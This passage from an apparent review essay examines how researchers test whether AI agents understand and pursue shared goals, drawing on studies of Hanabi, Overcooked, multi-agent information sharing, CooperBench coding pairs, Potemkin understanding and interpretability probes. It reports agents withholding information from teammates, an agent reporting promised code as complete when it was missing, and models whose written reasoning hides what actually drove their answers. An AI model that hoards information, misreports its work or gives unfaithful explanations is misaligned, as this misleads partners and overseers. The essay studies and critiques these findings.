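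To tell the effects apart, researchers have to keep the variety of training partners the same and change what the agent represents. The Hanabi scores give a rough example. SAD and SAD+AUX both learned by self-play, but SAD+AUX also learned to predict whether cards were playable. With other AI agents, SAD scored 3.0 points and SAD+AUX scored 21.1. Better information about the cards seems to have helped without more varied partners, although SAD+AUX still scored only 9.2 with people.

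Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training agents with and without an extra task, predicting the next state of the kitchen. To do this well, an agent had to anticipate both how the soup would progress and what its partner would do. Agents without the task did clearly worse with unfamiliar AI partners, even though they had trained across the same mix of partners and kitchens, so variety wasn't the only thing that mattered. But we can't credit the whole improvement to a partner model, because the task also taught the agent about the kitchen.

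Separate evidence suggests that the agent had some kind of partner model. A probe could predict from the agent's internal states whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the predictions became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted differently in the same kitchen state depending on how skilled its partner was. In one example, one pot needed one more onion and another needed two. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot, which needed two, apparently leaving the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it filled the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. The researchers didn't alter the states that the probe used, so we don't know whether those states caused the choice.

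Zhang and colleagues concede that these states carry information about a partner's general skill level but not its specific intentions. Every partner in training had the same soup as its goal, as was also the case for the agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained.

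## Is understanding the goal enough to make a good partner?

In several recent experiments, language-model agents cooperated badly despite clear instructions, in one case with the goal in front of them at every turn. This suggests that misunderstanding the goal is not the main reason teams fail.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Suppose someone plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. After a few rounds, a sensible player will predict rock and play paper. *Position* calls the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. Tests on people usually cover only prediction, because we assume that someone who expects rock will play paper. *Position* argues that we can't assume this about language models.

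In its experiments, the measure of literal theory of mind is the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret again, now added up over $T$ rounds. If the model earns $r_t$ in round $t$ and the best response to this partner would have earned $r_t^*$, it is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who chooses each move equally often averages 0. This is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but against one who always plays rock, the player could earn 1 point per round by always playing paper. The difference, called regret, is 1 point per round. One version of the language model Llama 2 did almost this badly against opponents who never changed their move. Its regret was 0.971 per round, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly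 96.8% of the time. Its regret would have been 0.048 if it had always played the move that beat its prediction.

The same thing happened in a cooperative game. In Battle of the Sexes, two players do best by choosing the same option, though each prefers a different one. The partner always made the same choice, so a model only had to match it. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, predicted the choice correctly 97.3% of the time, but its regret was 2.055 per round. Acting on its predictions would have reduced that to 0.216.

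The researchers then told a newer model, Llama 3, what its partner was about to do. In Battle of the Sexes, Llama 3's regret was still 1.343 per round, compared with 0.211 for a simple program that learned by trial and error. *Position* attributes much of the problem to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

Some models were better at acting than at predicting. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074 in rock, paper, scissors, slightly better than the simple program, but predicted just 63.7% of its opponent's moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's moves. Asking a system what its partner will do can therefore make it look better or worse at teamwork than it is.

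*Agentic Large Language Models* considers three explanations for the gap between prediction and action. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or the information may be present but disconnected from the process that selects actions. Some studies found that models did better when they had to predict the partner's move before choosing their own, which favours the second explanation. But Llama 3 still chose badly when its prompt included the partner's actual move, so failing to predict that move can't have been its only problem.

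These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The distinction still matters, because passing a false-belief test shows only that a model can predict.

### Ten agents and free information

Matching a partner's move takes some reasoning, so a model could fail at it even if its goal is for the team to succeed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which helping took almost no reasoning and had no downside for the helper.

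Ten agents, all copies of one model, worked for twenty rounds at an imaginary company. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as many times as it liked. It kept a copy of any piece it sent.

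Each finished task earned $10,000, credited to the agent that submitted it. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. An agent following them should answer every request. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to either answer or refuse.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that requested every missing piece, sent whatever others asked for, and submitted each task as soon as it was ready. Because an agent requests pieces in one round and submits in the next, ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. The program averaged 204, which the researchers used as the ceiling. It had no representation of revenue or a team, but it beat all eight language models they tested: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1.

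Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 161. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, a third as many as the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between general capability and output, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong one.

To separate willingness from skill, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, so a failure to ask couldn't explain a low score. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a refusal to share couldn't explain one. Five of the models scored as follows, as a percentage of the ceiling:

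| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost reached the ceiling once it no longer had to ask for information, so it was evidently willing to share. GPT-4.1 mini did badly even when every request was answered, which suggests it lacked skill. The other three did very well when the system replied to requests for them, but very badly when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understood the objective and actively withheld information.

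### Unwilling or unable to keep up?

The high scores with automatic replies don't show that an agent understood the group's goal. In that version, an agent that wanted only its own revenue would request the same pieces and submit the same tasks as one that wanted the group to do well. So o3's 94.9% shows only that it knew how to finish its own tasks.

The version with automatic requests doesn't isolate willingness either, because the agents still had to submit their own work. o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces when it had to handle other agents' requests, but submitted all such tasks when the system replied for it. Selfishness can't explain this difference, since an agent earns nothing from a finished task that it doesn't submit. Handling requests seems to have interfered with o3's other work.

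The results for o3-mini are even harder to explain as withholding, because it answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated. When the system began sending the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 103 tasks to about 35. It still answered 76.5% of requests, but it submitted only 60.7% of its ready tasks, down from 95.4%.

When a task needs four pieces, a modest fall in the response rate can greatly reduce the chance of completing it. If each request had an independent chance of an answer, the chance of getting all four would fall from 80% to 34%. This estimate is rough, because an agent can ask several holders and late answers still count. Unsubmitted tasks also account for some, but not all, of the lost output. Submitting every ready task would have brought o3-mini's total to about 58, not counting any new tasks it could then have started.

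Many pieces must therefore have failed to arrive in time, and we can't tell whether o3-mini withheld them or couldn't keep up. Overload is plausible, because the number of messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also received automatic requests and reached 99.1% and 90.7% of the ceiling, so overload would have to affect some models far more than others.

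The 94.6% figure is also uncertain. In a comparison of longer and shorter games, the paper reports a 70.5% response rate for o3-mini in what appear to be the same runs, perhaps because the researchers calculated it differently. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini did not become less responsive when the system took over the requests, and unwillingness explains even less of the collapse.

In another test, agents received $1,000 for each piece they sent, which nearly tripled o3's output. This is only limited evidence that o3 had lacked a motive to share, because much of the improvement apparently came from something other than answering more requests. o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%.

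### Can written reasoning reveal a motive?

Yadav and colleagues also looked for motives in the "private thoughts" that agents had to write on each turn to explain their strategy. A program searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. It found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the environment had no market. The researchers take the notes as confirmation that the failures were deliberate.

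However, the required format made agents write down their actions before their private thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that an agent's note explaining its strategy may therefore have been a justification made up afterwards. A note could still have affected later behaviour, because agents could see their own notes from earlier rounds.

Other evidence also shows that models' explanations can be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the correct option came first in every example question. Models then tended to choose the first option in new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. In another experiment, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this less than half the time. People also give confident but wrong explanations of their own choices.

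The notes from o3-mini are a problem for the claim of deliberate withholding. Only 0.1% of them contained the incriminating phrases, yet they came from runs in which it averaged 27.2 tasks. It did about as badly as o3 when the system sent the requests, but its notes were very different. Either o3-mini failed for some other reason, or notes don't reveal motives and the ones from o3 are weak evidence too.

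One of o3's notes suggests that it misunderstood the rules. The agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need", but it would have kept its copy anyway. The instructions printed in the paper call sending a "transfer" and don't mention that the sender keeps the information, although an agent could have noticed this from its own list. An agent that believed it would lose whatever it sent might hoard information even if it wanted the group to do well.

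### Two programmers and one code base

In the free-information experiment, every agent had the whole goal in its instructions. Partners often start with only part of the goal and have to learn the rest from each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same software. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

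The researchers had checked that the features were compatible by writing code that contained them all. They then compared pairs of agents with a single agent that had to build both features:

| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
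| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

In total, pairs passed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The average loss is 30% according to the paper's abstract, and 41% when adjusted for difficulty. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

A single agent knows about both features and has nothing to merge, so part of the gap comes from dividing work between partners who can't see each other's files. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams but didn't test any. Two people working under the same restrictions might also do worse than one.

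*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues, also found that models able to do tasks alone did worse when they had to collaborate, according to Khatua and colleagues. This makes it less likely that the gap is specific to merging code.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could talk passed no more tasks than pairs that couldn't. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same block of code and an ordinary merge can't combine the changes. This didn't raise the final pass rate, partly because most of the conflicts the messages prevented were ones that software could fix anyway. When an ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried automatic repairs. Before the repairs, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the repairs, both groups passed 27.9%.

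Khatua and colleagues also found that agents talked about where to edit but neglected what the code should do. In one task, two agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, which was supposed to be off by default, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, mainly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own version, and it reported the first option as on by default. Neither agent corrected the mistake, and the pair failed the task.

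The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to divide the files into separate ranges of lines, but said much less about making the features work together. Like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level, the pair pursued something that usually goes along with success, but here the researchers had put that substitute in the instructions.

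To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failures and sorted them into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one case, it promised a check at particular lines and reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
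- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange information they needed. For example, one asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

With only 50 cases, the order of the three could easily change in a larger sample. The expectation failures resemble the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The partner had described its behaviour, so the agent didn't have to predict it, but the agent didn't use that information when it wrote its own code.

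Khatua and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may contribute to these failures. Developers train models not to accept claims without evidence, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead the model. But an agent that can't open its partner's files has to rely on what the partner reports.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to later ones. GPT-6 Astra's success with the shared store doesn't show whether they do, because those agents had no requests to answer or promises to keep.

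### Knowing, pursuing and coordinating

An agent *knows* the goal if it has correct information about the outcome the team wants. It is *disposed to pursue* the goal if it acts to bring about that outcome, even when it gains nothing. It *coordinates* on the goal if its actions fit with its partners' actions. An agent can have any two of these without the third.

Suppose two kitchen robots can both report that they're making soup for a guest who can't eat onions. If one keeps chopping onions because it prioritizes finishing the recipe, it knows the goal but doesn't pursue it. If both try to make a soup she can eat, they may still fail to coordinate, with each leaving the onion stock cube for the other to remove.

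Whether an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it depends partly on what we mean by understanding. A system that recites the goal but ignores it has no internal goal model in that situation. So if understanding means having such a model, an agent that understands the goal is already guided by it to some extent. This doesn't settle how strongly the agent will pursue the goal when it competes with another aim.

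Even fully understanding the goal wouldn't guarantee coordination. Two people who share an intention in Bratman's sense can still resolve only the clashes they notice. Two human programmers who cared deeply about the grouping function could also have shipped it with the wrong default if neither had read the other's message carefully.

Coordination doesn't require every partner to know the goal, either. The program that finished 204 tasks followed three rules and had no information about the company's revenue. It succeeded because its designers knew the goal and had worked out how ten agents could achieve it together.

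These distinctions matter when fixing a bad partner. Explaining the goal again helps an agent that has misunderstood it, but it was unlikely to help o3, because o3's instructions already repeated the goal in every round.

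## How can a test tell understanding from performance?

John Searle and Ned Block each devised a thought experiment to show that good behaviour can never prove understanding. In Searle's Chinese room (1980), people outside a room pass questions in Chinese to a man inside who doesn't know the language. He matches the characters by shape and uses a rule book in English to choose which characters to pass back. The people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it does nothing that the man doesn't do.

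One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its symbol for onions to real onions. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols. Critics also pointed out that we can judge whether other people understand only by their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

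This dispute is about full comprehension. Searle puts no limit on what the rule book contains, so it could tell the man to keep a note of what the guest can't eat and check it before every answer. The room would then have an internal goal model, but Searle would still deny that it understood anything. Neither watching the system nor looking inside it would change his mind. But his argument gives us no reason to expect the room to serve the guest something they can't eat.

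### A machine that looks everything up

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, and Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine passes the test, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

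The same trick could in principle control a robot. Its sensors could have limited resolution without affecting its behaviour, so there would be only finitely many different inputs they could deliver in an hour. The programmers could then list a suitable movement for every possible sequence of inputs, including those in which a guest phones about onions.

One objection is that nobody could build the list. Block roughly estimates that an hour of typing allows $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The same problem arises in a kitchen. If only twenty details matter, such as which stove ring works and who is coming to dinner, and each can take three values, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, even ignoring the order in which things happen.

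Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. He is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The objection is still a good one for someone testing a real partner. A complete table can't explain why a system does well across a wide range of situations that its designers didn't foresee, but a simpler mechanism could. Block suggests that a smaller table plus a bag of tricks might do as well as ordinary people, since people get bored and misread sentences.

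His argument concerns whether we can infer a particular kind of internal organisation from functional competence. It also shows that it is too loose to define an internal goal model as any state that carries the relevant information and affects behaviour. The machine has such a state in a sense, because its place in the list after the guest's call depends on the call and determines what it does next. But the list stores the news about onions separately in every possible continuation, so nothing connects stopping the knife with putting back the stock cube. A good test should therefore look for one state that affects many different actions.

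### Changing one thing in the kitchen

Behaviour can still distinguish a partner that tracks the goal from one that follows a fixed routine, provided the two would act differently. Animal psychologists use a test of this kind called outcome devaluation. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then let the rat press the lever again without giving it any food, because it might otherwise learn from tasting the food that pressing no longer produces anything it wants. If the rat presses less, it must have had some information about what the lever produced.

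A test for the soup partner could work as follows:

1. Have the person and the system make onion soup until the system does its part reliably. Check that it can also carry out every action the tests call for, such as moving a pot, when someone asks it to.
2. In each test, change one thing in a way that the system hasn't met before. Record what it does before anyone corrects it.
3. Pair each test with a control that looks or sounds similar but gives the system no reason to change what it is doing.
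4. Write down the predictions beforehand as movements.

An observer should describe movements because ordinary words for actions already assume a motive. In a later essay, Block notes that the motions of throwing something might be a dance to shake off ants if they had a different mental cause. The observer should record that the knife stopped, not that the system was being considerate.

| Change | Fixed routine | Partner that tracks the goal | Control: carry on as before |
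|---|---|---|---|
| The guest phones to say that onions make her ill | Keeps chopping onions | Stops chopping and leaves out the stock cube | She says her neighbour can't eat onions |
| The ring under the usual pot stops heating | Keeps filling that pot | Moves the pot to another ring | Only the ring's indicator light fails |
| A friend brings a finished soup for the guest | Keeps cooking | Stops cooking and serves it | The friend is carrying soup for someone else |
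| The person walks away from a soup that needs stirring | Does only its own job while the soup burns | Stirs, or calls the person back | The person leaves when the stirring is done |

The controls detect systems that rely on keywords or guessing. The rule that stops the knife when someone says "can't eat" would miss the guest's remark about being ill and then wrongly stop for the neighbour. A system that stopped or carried on at random would get both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time, so it would get five pairs in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

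A system could pass all four tests by following four separate rules. Testers can make this explanation less plausible by keeping some changes secret and combining changes, for instance by having the ring fail just after the guest phones. Even then, success wouldn't show that the system regards the goal as shared. As with the children whose adult partner stopped playing, a system that wanted the soup only for itself would have a reason to call the person back. Failure is ambiguous too, because a system may know the goal but not pursue it.

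### Correct definitions, wrong examples

If we ask a language model what the goal is instead of watching it work towards that goal, a good answer may tell us less about its understanding than the same answer from a person would. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). If someone can define a haiku, we assume she can recognise one. That assumption is usually right because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake when she writes haikus.

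To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

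Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must have the concept right. A language model may interpret the concept in a way no human would, so the same inference can fail for a model. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but still has the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

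The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of each concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

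The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The models misjudged examples about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported failure rate for judging examples is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

In another test, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own text in a separate conversation. On the same scale, this inconsistency averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. So some models didn't even misunderstand concepts consistently. A model's apparent coherence also evidently depends a lot on the test, since o3-mini scored 0.66 on a third one, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had made up.

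A correct definition may be too weak a sign of understanding, since teachers don't trust a student who can only recite. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct judgments about examples, and success on further examples improved only modestly. But they didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts make the same mistakes; they argue from examples that such people wouldn't. Many people can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it, so some of the models' failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than a strange understanding of the concept. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may fail at quite different rates.

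In the soup example, the tester should ask for more than "We're making a soup without onions." The tester could have the system sort a cupboard into safe and unsafe ingredients, write a recipe and correct someone else's. But these tasks still test only what the system says. It could do all of them and keep chopping onions, much as some models correctly predicted a partner's move and still chose badly.

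### Testing for common ground

Partners also have to know that they mean the same thing. Psychologists call this common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share and know they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from earlier research on pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 similar-looking pieces and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions.

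Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. After a practice puzzle, they solved four more with the same pieces in different arrangements, so the partners could have settled on short names for the pieces. Half the Helpers could see the Worker's progress. In earlier studies, pairs of people without a shared view compensated by talking more, asking more questions and correcting more misunderstandings.

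Pairs with a shared view got more puzzles exactly right (p < 0.001), as expected, but pairs without one didn't use more words (p = 0.65). When the person was the Helper and the pair had no shared view, the model asked for clarification less often and the person made fewer corrections. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked whether it was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction, when it could have asked the person to describe the board.

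The pairs didn't get better with practice either. One person told the model to place a cream piece and then to rotate it. In the next puzzle, the person asked for the same piece in a different place. The model put it there without rotating it, and the person had to ask for the rotation again. Poelitz and colleagues plausibly describe this as forgetting an earlier repair, but the arrangement had changed, and a cautious partner might have waited to be told whether to rotate the piece.

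The model needed identifiers such as "ID 10" to move pieces, and some people adopted them after it had mentioned them. The model, however, kept repeating long descriptions where people would say "the checkerboard". Poelitz and colleagues caution that using the same words doesn't prove common ground, because a model can repeat phrases from earlier in the conversation. They therefore also check whether the right piece ends up in the right place.

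The score for the finished puzzle is also ambiguous. With a shared view, a person can spot and correct the model's mistakes, so a good result may come more from the person's attention than from common ground. Without a shared view, a bad result might come from poor vision, unhelpful instructions from the researchers or a failure to keep track of the partner. The study included no pairs of people using the same typed interface, so its comparison with human partners relies on older experiments. It also tested only one model, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently.

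### Reading a state and then changing it

Internal tests address a question that behavioural tests leave open, namely what produces the behaviour. The usual starting point is a probe. If $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the network's state at some point, a linear probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ and calculates

$$w \cdot x + b.$$

The probe's result shows whether the information is present. If every positive training example is a conversation about a guest who can't eat onions and every negative one is about the weather, the probe may learn to detect any talk of food. The negative examples should therefore include conversations about guests who love onions and guests who can't eat nuts.

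An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, and the probes for partners' speeds in Overcooked had the same limit. The next step is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes too. Beckmann and Queloz give a clear example in Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers kept a quarter of all possible games out of its training by excluding certain openings. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it wasn't just recalling memorised games.

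In 2023, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's internal states, and the best were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Linear probes failed at first because the researchers were looking for "black" and "white", but they worked almost perfectly once Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours". When researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record to choose its moves.

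The board is a fact about the world, not a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to studying a goal, because it describes probes that read a game-playing agent's plan for moving through a level. The researchers added the directions the probes had learned to the agent's internal state, for example to mark squares on a short route as ones it would never use. This changed both the plan the probes read and the agent's behaviour, but an agent can change its route without changing its goal.

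*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to move to a goal on a grid. Probes could recover information about the positions of the goal and the agent. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing internal values in one run with the corresponding values from another run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. A model that relied on those values should have chosen a different move, but patching one layer of the network at a time did not change its move in any of the 456 runs.

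The paper's explanation is that the information is spread across many layers. If so, changing one copy may do little while the others remain intact. The experiment can't rule out that the probes instead found a by-product the model doesn't use. In 144 control runs where the patch shouldn't have changed the best move, it never did. This is weak evidence, though, because a patch with no effect would pass the same control.

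*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer method that works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that retrieve information from earlier in the text. A head forms a "query" for the information it needs, compares it with "keys" that label what is available, and copies the matching "values". Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt helps locate "goal heads". Replacing only the query changes what a head looks for, while replacing the keys and values changes what it finds. The researchers use these transplants to steer the model towards a chosen sub-goal in a fresh prompt. Successful steering is evidence that the transplanted state helps select the sub-goal, but not that the model represents its partner as sharing it.

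If the soup partner has a single "no onions" state, suppressing it after the phone call should make the partner chop onions and use the stock cube again. Adding the state when nobody has phoned should stop both. An equally large change to an unrelated state should have neither effect. If only the chopping changes, the state may control only chopping. A very large change could push the network into a condition that never occurs in ordinary use, so the test should use values that real phone calls produce.

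Researchers can also test whether a mechanism can produce correct answers by itself. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, much as hours wrap around at 12. At first the network memorised the sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could also do sums it had never seen. To track the shift from memorisation to a general mechanism, they disabled the general mechanism and measured how well the network did from memorisation, then disabled everything else and measured the general mechanism alone. Beckmann and Queloz count such a mechanism as principled understanding, because one procedure replaces thousands of separate facts.

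Large language models are rarely so tidy, and even when one contains a good mechanism, cruder ones may determine its output. In one case Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises sounded implausible. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts were good enough by then. A kitchen system might likewise use its "no onions" state while chopping but fall back on the standard recipe when making the stock, so testers would have to repeat the intervention at that stage too.

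## How can a partner be designed for reliable observable behaviour?

Testing a system's internal states requires access to its network, and the results can still be ambiguous. Many designers instead decide how a good partner should behave, train or program the system to behave that way, and leave open what happens inside it.

### Turning requirements into measurements

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people expect of each other in joint work and asked what an automated teammate would need. In paraphrase, it must:

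1. agree to work together and help maintain common ground;
2. model its teammates' intentions and actions;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. be directable, so that others can change what it does as priorities change;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret its teammates' signals;
7. negotiate goals;
8. plan jointly, treating every plan as open to revision;
9. help direct attention to what matters;
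10. help keep down the cost of coordinating.

The list isn't purely about behaviour. The first challenge includes understanding and accepting the joint goals, and the second asks for a partner model. But a designer could measure at least three of the requirements by observation alone:

- For predictability, stop the work at random moments and ask the person what the system will do next. The score is how much more often the person is right than someone who always guesses the system's most common action.
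- For directability, change an instruction in the middle of the task. Record how often the system complies, how long it takes, and whether it drops anything the new instruction didn't affect.
- For signalling status, cause a fault, such as a stove ring that slowly loses heat. Record whether the system reports it before the soup is spoiled, and how often it reports trouble when there is none.

The last measure includes false alarms because designers often cause them when trying to fix a partner's failure to warn. When ice forms on one wing, an aircraft's automation can compensate without the crew noticing, until it nears its limit and the pilots have to take over unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues object that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the situation.

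They also warn that the requirements can conflict. A system that adapts to its user's working style may become harder to predict, and the user may then be less willing to adapt to it. A single score for teamwork would not show this conflict.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

An agent that uses a private convention is unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its copy. A stranger will probably have settled on a different one, so their expected score together is about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that both strangers can single out without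 prior agreement, and they score 0.9 every time if they both choose it.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play changes the objective to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and scores unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a relabelling. In the lever game, each $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. Relabelling may turn the partner's policy from "pull lever 3" into "pull lever 7", so the agent gains nothing by favouring any one of the nine.

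In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player in every training game. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then fails, because the partner may see the same cards as blue. With shuffling, SAD agents' average score when paired with separately trained copies rose from 3.0 to 18.3, excluding the worst agent trained with shuffling and the worst trained without it.

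Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but with different people on each deck. Other-Play scored higher on 15 decks and tied on two. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. The self-play agent had done almost as well as Other-Play when paired with other AI agents, so that test was a poor predictor of these results. The researchers call the human results preliminary.

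Other-Play needs the designer to supply the game's symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. Shuffling colours also removes only codes that depend on particular colours. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns a broader set of equivalences than relabelling provides.

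### Varying the partner or the kitchen

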